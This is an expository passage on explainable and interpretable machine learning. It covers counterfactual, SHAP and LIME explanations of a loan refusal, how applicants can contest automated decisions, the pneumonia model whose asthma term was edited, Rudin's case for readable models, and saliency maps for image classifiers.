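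LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Dana's file, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weights serve as the explanation. A positive weight on income means that, among files close to hers, the score tends to rise with income. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while LIME describes how the model treats files like hers, and its description is only as good as the fit of the weighted sum. Different methods can therefore give widely different accounts of the same refusal, and a lender can influence what the applicant is told by choosing among them or by building a model whose explanations look harmless.

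### The nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation would give Dana a target. The search for one is a problem of finding the nearest point with a different result:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad c_f(x_0+\delta)\neq c_f(x_0)$$

Here *x*₀ is her file, *δ* is a change to it, and *c* is the model's decision, approve or refuse. The task is to find the smallest change that turns the refusal into an approval. Deciding which change is smallest requires an exchange rate between different quantities, such as a year of age and $1,000 of savings. Whoever designs the search chooses the rate, and Huang and Grote point out that it is contentious whether any sensible one exists.

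Günther and colleagues call a solution to this problem a strong counterfactual. A weak counterfactual is any file that gets the other decision, however much it differs from the applicant's. The programs lenders can use search by trial and improvement, so they usually find a similar file that would be approved, but it may not be the closest one.

The explanation-cards paper gives the example of an applicant with Dana's age, income and balance. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests increasing it to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 so that she can save $5,000 a year and have the extra $10,000 at 34.

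The bank has told her only that a file with age 32, income $50,000 and balance $14,000 would pass. She will never submit that exact file, because she will be two years older and earning more when she reapplies. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold then, which Günther and colleagues call stability of the counterfactual. She probably also assumes that if $14,000 is enough, $16,000 is too, which is called monotonicity. She may even pass the advice on to a friend with a similar file, assuming that people like her need roughly the same increase.

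All of this depends on the decision boundary, the line that separates approvals from refusals in the space of possible files. If the boundary is smooth and the approvals all lie on the side with higher balances, Dana's plan will work. But a random forest, a popular model that combines the votes of many decision trees, can have a ragged boundary with small islands of approval surrounded by refusals. Günther and colleagues show an example in which moving further in the recommended direction turns the approval back into a refusal. If the file the bank found lies on such an island, Dana could save for two years, reapply at 34 with $14,000 and be refused again. The explanation would still have been correct, because a 32-year-old with her old income and $14,000 would have been approved.

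Even with a smooth boundary, counterfactuals show what would have to be different but not how to bring it about, as Huang and Grote stress. Counterfactuals also usually treat features as if each could change alone. But savings depend on income, and a second job that increases both might also shorten the time the applicant has spent with her main employer. Some researchers therefore prefer to recommend actions and use a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

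Advice that gets an applicant approved may also fail to make her more likely to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as changing both the decision and the underlying facts, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. Suppose Dana borrows $10,000 from her sister and leaves it in her account for the week of the application. She has followed the advice exactly, but she is no more likely to repay the loan.

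### What an explanation card adds

An explanation card is a short text that accompanies an explanation and sets out which conclusions the recipient can draw from it. The lender has to write it because only the lender can examine the boundary. For a counterfactual *x*₍C₎, the lender looks for a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on every feature such that the model approves every file in between:

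$$f(x)\geq t\quad\text{for all } x \text{ with } l<x<u,\qquad l<x_C<u$$

Here *f* is the score and *t* is the pass mark. Some limits may be infinite, so the card can include a promise that more savings will never hurt.

Dana's card might show that the advice holds for anyone aged 30 to 36 with an income above $48,000 and a balance of at least $14,000. (These limits are invented.) Her plan fits these limits, so she can start saving. If the card showed that the advice held only up to age 33, she would know before she began that two years was too long.

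The sample card by Günther and colleagues comes from a decision tree they trained on German credit records. The applicant has no savings and is advised to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this will work as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Similar applicants under 26.5, with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks saved, are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

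The condition about the checking account is a good reason to use the cards. Few applicants would guess that opening an ordinary bank account could spoil their chances, and they would not have learned this from the counterfactual alone. A careful reader might also wonder whether a model with such a rule should be deciding on loans.

A card can show that an explanation is bad but can't fix it. If the region of approval is tiny, the card will show that the advice is nearly useless. For SHAP, the proposed card covers the 50 most similar cases and adds a band to the plot to show how much the model's output changes when one feature changes alone. If the band is wide, the reader should not draw conclusions about the output from the plot. A card is also no help if the bank replaces its model before Dana reapplies.

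### When an explanation rules something out

Dana can't see the boundary, and a great many different models could have produced the same letter. In the November 2026 version of their paper on informativeness, Günther and colleagues made this into a precise test. Let *F* be the set of all models that the bank might be using, as far as Dana knows, and let *f* be the real one. Her result lets her discard every model that would have scored her differently. The explanation lets her discard those that don't fit the explanation either:

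$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\ \text{the explanation of } f \text{ at } x_0 \text{ is also valid for } g\}$$

Now draw a random sample *S* of other applicants and write down every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it shortens this list:

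$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

If the list stays the same for practically every sample of any size, the explanation is uninformative. Dana could have drawn the same conclusions about other files, including her own future file, from the refusal alone.

For models of unlimited complexity, this is the usual outcome. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the file, and its depth is the largest number of tests it can apply before reaching an answer. Suppose Dana knows that the bank uses a decision tree but not how deep it is. For any finite sample of applicants and any scores assigned to them, a deep enough tree can give exactly those scores and still produce Dana's SHAP values, because it can treat each applicant in the sample as a tiny exception. A tree limited to *K* tests has at most 2ᴷ endpoints. This limits how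 many exceptions it can make, so Dana's explanation starts to exclude some possibilities.

The results for other methods follow the same pattern. A gradient is the slope of the score at exactly her file, which LIME approximates.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The slope has a maximum size and can't change abruptly |
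| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree has a maximum depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a maximum depth, or the score can change only so fast and the bank also reports the score at the counterfactual |
| Strong counterfactual | None of the types above | Always, for the types above |

A strong counterfactual is the approved file nearest to Dana's. Every file closer to hers would be refused, so she learns about a whole region instead of a single point. Hardly any practical search method can guarantee that it has found the nearest approval.

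SHAP scores can be uninformative even when the model is additive. If the contribution of income can jump up and down without limit, knowing its value at $50,000 gives no information about its value at $50,100. Collecting explanations from other refused applicants doesn't help either. Günther and colleagues proved that if one explanation of a given kind is uninformative, any finite number of them is too, though their result for a fourth method, called anchors, needs an extra condition.

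The test is strict in that an explanation counts as uninformative if it makes a ragged boundary very unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future research. Most banks presumably don't use models designed to treat every customer as an exception. The test is lenient in another way, because an explanation passes if it settles the model's behaviour in even a tiny region around her file. The researchers also accept that uninformative explanations can still help programmers explore data or look for bugs.

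For the explanation to inform Dana, the bank also has to disclose some limit on its model. It could tell her that the tree has at most four levels, but she would probably find the limits on an explanation card easier to use. The explanation-cards paper proves that a counterfactual becomes informative once the lender supplies a region in which it holds. If the bank used a model simple enough to read, it could give her the model itself.

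### An error nearby

Suppose instead that Dana disputes the refusal because she is sure she would repay the loan. Legal scholars have suggested that she would have grounds to object if an explanation showed that the model defied common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues produced an example of such behavior with a decision tree trained on 800 German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight of 0.0614, indicating that a larger request helped.

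This breaks two rules of thumb, that nearly identical people should get the same decision and that asking for more money shouldn't make approval easier. The researchers chose the most extreme case among the refused applicants, and they had set no limit on the tree's depth. The tree was right for only 68% of the test cases, although accepting everyone would have been right for about 70%. A tree limited to three levels reached 73%.

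Even so, they argue that the applicant can't infer from the absurdity that the refusal was wrong. One of the two decisions, at 1,344 or at 1,382, is probably mistaken, but it could be the approval. They prove the general point with a toy model in which each applicant's only feature is their true probability of repaying, a number between 0 and 1. The bank wants to lend to people above 0.5, but its faulty model instead accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75.

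An applicant at 0.2 is refused a loan. She learns that an almost identical applicant, at 0.26, would be accepted, and complains of inconsistency. She is right that the model has made an error, but the error is accepting the other applicant, who has only a 26% chance of repaying. If the bank corrected its model, it would refuse them both.

LIME can mislead in a similar way. When the true probability of repaying is around 0.6, the toy model's score wrongly falls as that probability rises. Yet the model correctly accepts everyone whose probability is between 0.5 and 0.7.

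Common sense can also be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can sign a binding contract. It may also have reason to be wary of a very high income, which sometimes comes from unstable self-employment. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even when the rule of thumb is correct, a model that violates it is only shown to be wrong about some case similar to the applicant's. Almost every model makes some errors, so the bank can admit this one and keep its decision.

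### Evidence about this decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence relevant to the applicant's own case. The standard for all three is the bank's own policy of lending to people whose chance of repaying exceeds some threshold.

Dana could ask what result other, equally good models would have given her. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices produce models that perform equally well overall but give different results for some individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 give Dana a refusal while 40 give her an approval. Either the 60 or the 40 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, provided that her data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model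 it used.

That is a strong reason to look at her case again. It seems a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, because the calculation doesn't show which group is wrong, and most of the models in this example still refuse her. If 99 of the 100 accepted her, the bank would find its choice much harder to defend.

Wrong data give Dana a more straightforward ground for challenging the refusal. The bank may have an old salary on file, count a debt twice or confuse her with someone of the same name. If she can prove the correct value and the bank's model approves her with it, the bank can uphold the refusal only by rejecting its own model's result. To make this case, she needs to see her data and be able to rerun the model with the correction.

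From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state has since adopted rules that extend the meaning of financial services under the law to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A customer who can correct the data may still have to rely on the bank to rerun the model honestly.

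Dana could also produce a fact that the model has no input for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. The refusal may have been reasonable given the features in the model but still be unreasonable given everything the bank now knows. Since the model can't take the contract into account, a loan officer has to judge how much it improves her chance of repaying, and Dana has to make the case to the officer.

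Meeting these demands would cost lenders money, because they would have to train and check many models instead of one and answer individual submissions. They would also have to accept some risk that outsiders could work out how the model operates. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision is otherwise close to meaningless, and that a lender that cannot provide such evidence should perhaps not automate the decision.

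### What a counterfactual can still do for a challenge

Huang and Grote view counterfactuals less negatively, partly because they think contesting a decision requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn it. By that standard, the applicant who would have got the loan by asking for 38 more has a decent case. A bank could object that almost anyone can find an odd result for an application similar to their own, and that it can't review every refusal. A reasonable test would be how similar the other application is and how glaring the oddity is. This case meets both parts, since adding only 38 to a request of 1,344 would have turned a refusal into an approval.

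Discrimination is a bigger exception. Suppose the bank's model would have approved Dana if she had been a man, with everything else in her file unchanged. The argument about nearby errors doesn't apply here, because her complaint is that the decision depended on her sex, which the law forbids. Her complaint is valid even if the model correctly predicted that she would default. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside, so the two papers are compatible on this point.

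That counterfactual can be hard to find. It need not be the smallest change, so an ordinary search may return the advice about savings instead. Huang and Grote argue that Dana should be able to rely on that advice anyway. The search is harder still when it has to cover combinations of characteristics. For example, a model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man. The number of combinations to check roughly doubles with each additional characteristic.

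Lenders may also leave sex and race out of the model, so a counterfactual cannot switch them. The model can still discriminate through proxies, which are features that stand in for sex or race. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned that rent and employment records can be proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A counterfactual that mentions Dana's rental history might lead her to suspect discrimination, but she would need data on many other applicants to show that rental history was a proxy for race.

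The two papers agree about wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she might work out that hers was already lower and spot the mistake. But the bank could just as easily tell her something about her savings, which wouldn't reveal the mistake. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable.

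A counterfactual can, however, help someone recognise which missing fact to bring forward. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. The prediction presumably reflects the fact that vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but without it he might never have thought to mention his diagnosis. Similarly, if Dana learns that her balance decided the outcome, she can show the bank the savings she keeps elsewhere.

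Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants should be able to run a limited number of their own queries on the model. This is close to the access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for correcting data, and it avoids much of the problem with uninformative explanations. Dana could not map the whole boundary this way, but she only wants to know whether she would have been approved with the right balance on file. One query answers that directly, so she doesn't need to infer anything about other files.

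Questions are limited because too many answers could let someone copy the model or extract private information from it. Dana would have to choose her questions carefully, and she may not know which facts about herself matter. Huang and Grote suggest giving applicants a case worker who knows the law, the model and earlier disputes, and who would therefore know what to ask, as a doctor does with a patient who has an unexplained headache. Paying case workers would remove the main commercial attraction of counterfactuals, which is that a computer can produce them for almost nothing.

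## A pneumonia model whose error could be read and removed

Dana can only question the bank's model from outside, but a hospital can choose a model that its own staff can read. A mid-1990s pneumonia study became the standard example of why it might want to. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described that study in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and trained a new model on some of its data.

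The goal of the study was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another method tested produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than average. Without that treatment, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home people who urgently needed care.

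The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthmatic patients, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women had also received intensive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which calculates a score by adding up weighted factors. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

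An accuracy test would not have exposed the error. Researchers test a model on patients they kept out of the training data, and the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care. A model that treats asthma as protective therefore predicts their outcomes accurately, and correcting it would probably lower its score. Caruana (2017) later told an audience that even a model trained on a million patients, with excellent test results, isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

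### What the new model learned

The data described 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, using 46 features, including age, medical history and blood tests. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also trained models on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge.

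They measured accuracy by AUC, which for the pneumonia data is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
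| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs ranked first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The table doesn't include the neural networks of the 1990s, but they had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the pneumonia data, so the new model recovered most of the accuracy that the original project had given up.

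The model also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers in the 1990s study had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if an investigation confirmed it.

Other oddities came from the records. The heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model's curve across that range was not based on any data.

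The curve for age was flat up to 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers wondered whether retirement explained the first jump, since it can change people's insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data. The curve also dipped after 100, probably because the data included very few people that old. The model can't confirm any of these explanations, but if it had been a neural network, nobody would have seen the jumps or asked what caused them.

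### How the curves are learned and read

The full name for this kind of model is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. For a risk of death *p*, its formula is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. *β*₀ is everyone's starting score. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as temperature, into a number of points. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and a doctor can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. A curve that can bend is more realistic, since a patient's temperature can be dangerously low or high.

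All the curves start out flat. The training program takes one feature, say age, and fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors. The tree might split patients at 66, with slightly more points for those above. The program adds a fraction of that step to the age curve, moves on to the next feature, and repeats the cycle many times until the steps build up into curves. Each tree uses only one feature, so the model remains a sum of separate curves. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites evidence that this method generally performs better than other ways of fitting the curves.

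Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random resamplings of the patients and averaged the results. The variation between the 100 versions gave each curve error bars. The program then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they explained the remaining errors and kept the best ten. One of these pairs was age and cancer, because cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. Finally, the program shifted each curve so that its average over the training patients was zero. Points above zero mean more risk than average, and removing a curve leaves the average score unchanged.

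A doctor can read the pneumonia model as a set of 56 graphs, or sort its terms by how many points each adds for one patient. The readmission model has over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read through, but usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning within 30 days. The six largest terms were all drugs, most of them used in chemotherapy, and together they added over 1.5 points, which more than quadruples the odds. A doctor could infer that the patient had a cancer that was not responding to treatment, though the model contains only the association between the drugs and readmission.

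### Removing the asthma term

Suppose an asthmatic patient arrives with pneumonia. (The numbers are invented, apart from the starting score, which is close to the real one.)

| Term | Points as learned | Points after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | -2.2 | -2.2 |
| Age | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Blood test | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Asthma | -0.4 | 0 |
| Total | -1.0 | -0.6 |
| Risk of death | 27% | 35% |

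The last row comes from converting the total *s* back into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 30%, the edit changes the decision about this patient from sending her home to admitting her.

Zero is still too low, though, because an asthmatic who doesn't get intensive care is in more danger than other patients. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the term so that asthma adds risk. With +0.4 instead of 0, the patient's risk would be 45%. But the expert has to supply that number from medical knowledge, because the data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care.

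Editing one term can also go wrong when features tend to occur together. Asthmatic patients often wheeze, and the study recorded wheezing as a separate feature. The model may have split the benefit of intensive care between the two, with -0.4 for asthma and -0.2 for wheezing, in which case setting the asthma term to zero would correct only part of the error. The model might also give one feature too many points and a related one too few, so that the two errors cancel out in patients who have both. Removing one of those terms would make the predictions for these patients worse.

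Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model can hide the error without removing much of it. The asthmatic patients are still in the data, and they still survived unusually often. If wheezing identifies most of them, the new model can attribute their lower risk to wheezing. Suppose wheezing contributed nothing before retraining and contributes -0.3 afterward. The patient above, if she wheezes, now has a predicted risk of 29%, and the hospital sends her home again. The error is almost as large as before and harder to spot, because a doctor who would object at once to "asthma lowers the risk" might overlook a small negative number for wheezing. Keeping asthma in the model and editing its term at least leaves the error where people can see it. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining changes the curves for the remaining features, so the whole model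 needs checking again.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use inherently interpretable models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are.

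An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin thinks the real formula may not use race at all, and that the simple model may have shown a link to race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

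This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model, and weaker against a counterfactual like Dana's, which can be exactly true of one application.

Rudin also argued that black boxes are not usually more accurate when the data are a table of meaningful features. She compared COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person, with a model of three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On records from one Florida county, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS is also more exposed to typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of the facts, over half of the questionnaires will contain an error.

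She theorized that this happens because the many models that fit the same data about equally well probably include one that people can read. Researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. She proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

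Her critics replied that the data for many problems don't come as a table of meaningful features. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that interpretable models can't adequately handle many interesting real-world problems, and cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The asthma case complicates that argument, because the model with the best test results might not have produced the best results for patients.

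The objection is much stronger for images, text and driving. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts this and suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. One of them identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training data. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were made from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but a neural network still computes the resemblance, so part of the process remains opaque. Some developers of self-driving cars have tried a similar compromise with concepts.

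Another objection is that readable models are expensive to build, and Rudin concedes much of it. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scorecard by hand. She replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. That is probably true for society as a whole, but it may not be true for the company that pays the analyst. A company also can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

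### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Recent comparisons support Rudin less clearly than the pneumonia results did. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of published comparisons on tabular data, found that neural networks' advantage on larger datasets had narrowed.

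A larger and more current test is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that ranks models on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. The leaderboard includes the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, a modern version of the pneumonia model. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduced the standings of late October 2026 in *TabAbax*:

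| Model | Type | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Black box, trained in advance on many other tables | 1,957 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Black box, boosted trees | 1,336 |
| EBM, tuned | Additive with pairs | 1,220 |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum | 949 |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat EBM on about two datasets in three, and Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM on nearly all of them. On average, the best black boxes now do noticeably better than EBM on tabular data, though in 2018 Rudin could reasonably say that the choice of model made little difference.

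An average doesn't determine the result on any particular problem, however. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that EBM scored 0.8430 at detecting heart disease, against 0.8440 for TabICL, a model of the same general type as Kumo-Tabular. EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes. Even the comparison with XGBoost varies between sets of problems. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that EBM did better than XGBoost on one collection of problems that involve predicting a quantity. On TabArena's 13 problems of that kind, EBM did much worse than XGBoost.

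The only way to find out how much accuracy a readable model would lose is to build one for the problem at hand, which makes Rudin's milder proposal, to report the accuracy of the alternatives, look like the more sensible of the two. The leaderboard would also miss the kind of error that the pneumonia tests missed. Erickson and colleagues deliberately chose datasets in which the test cases resemble the training cases, so a model that had learned to treat asthma as protective would score higher for it.

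### Equally accurate models with different curves

The Rashomon set also poses a problem for Rudin. If many models fit the data equally well, many readable ones probably do too, and their curves may disagree. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different training methods could produce additive models that were equally accurate but contradicted each other. Models that relied on only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. The researchers judged tree-based additive models, like the pneumonia model, the most trustworthy.

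A hospital might train one model in which asthma clearly lowers the predicted risk and another, just as accurate, in which several related terms share the effect. Its doctors would catch the error in the first model but could easily miss it in the second. Each model's curves accurately show how it calculates risk, but neither set is a reliable guide to medicine. Training several models and comparing their curves would help, though doctors would have more to read.

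Some curves are also hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pairwise terms in models such as EBM are often too irregular for practitioners to compare with what they know. He restricts each pair to a single smooth hump. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. *No silver bullet* argues more broadly that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and that even supposedly interpretable models need explaining.

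### Language models built to be read

Researchers have started to apply the additive idea to text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), of the company Guide Labs, describe Steerling-8B, a language model that is mostly an ordinary neural network but has a layer before the output that represents the text as a mixture of concepts. Each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of every word the model might produce, and these contributions add up exactly to the final score, as the points do in the pneumonia model. A user can reduce a concept's contribution without retraining the model, much as a doctor can edit the asthma term.

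This required a large set of labels. The team built software that sorted text into more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The concept layer accounts for only 4% of the model's eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In experiments that varied computing power about a thousandfold, the layer imposed a small penalty that stayed the same as the model grew. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

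This is good evidence against the assumption that a readable design must make a language model much less capable, although this model, at eight billion parameters, is small compared with the leading systems. It is still much less readable than a scorecard. Part of the score comes from a remainder that no named concept covers. The network that detects the concepts is as opaque as any other, so a user may learn that a medical concept made a word more likely without learning why the network detected that concept. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned about inherent interpretability in general, someone also has to verify that the concepts mean what their labels suggest.

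### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the model?

Caruana and Rudin both assume that people who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Some had a version with two features and others had one with eight. All versions made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

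People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely when those predictions were good. Most participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it did not account for the unusual combination. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

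In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but did about as well as the others when they received it.

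The replications so far seem to be the team's own, and all four experiments used simple weighted-sum models of apartment prices and participants with no special expertise. The result may not apply to a doctor, who knows from years of training that something is wrong when she reads that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The researchers themselves had found the model's weakness by reading its weights. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms, so they made up an apartment to exploit this. They had time to study the model and were looking for faults, as Caruana and colleagues were when they went through the pneumonia curves. The participants had to estimate a price, and a one-line warning about the bathrooms helped them more than the weights did. A hospital could use both methods. Experts could read and edit the curves before the model goes into use, and doctors could get an automatic warning when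 a patient is unlike those in the training data.

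## Image classifiers with planted faults: do explanations reveal them?

The researchers could find and remove the asthma error because the pneumonia model had a term labelled "asthma". A model that reads X-ray images has no such labels. Its inputs are the brightness values of perhaps 50,000 pixels, and nobody can tell from its millions of internal numbers whether it has learned to recognise a disease or something else in the picture.

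An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, learns whatever predicts the category in its training images, including spurious cues. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a pneumonia detector that relied on markings on the X-rays. The markings differed between hospitals, and so did the share of patients with pneumonia. As in the asthma example, an accuracy test on images from the same hospitals would not expose the error.

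Specialists call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hans got about 90% of the answers right by watching how the questioner reacted.

### How a saliency map is made

The classifier calculates a score *S* for a category, such as "pneumonia", from the pixels of an image *x*. The simplest saliency map gives each pixel *i* the slope, or gradient, of that score:

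$$E_i(x)=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope measures how fast the score rises as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Suppose an X-ray has only two pixels, *x*₁ in a hospital tag and *x*₂ in the lung, and the score is 2*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. Brightening the tag pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, but the same change to the lung pixel raises it by only 0.05. The map shows the tag pixel four times as strongly as the lung pixel, so the engineer can see that something is wrong. In a real network the slopes vary from image to image, but a computer can calculate all the slopes for an image in one pass back through the network.

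Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, and researchers have proposed many variants. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Gradient-times-input multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes as the image fades in from a blank one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

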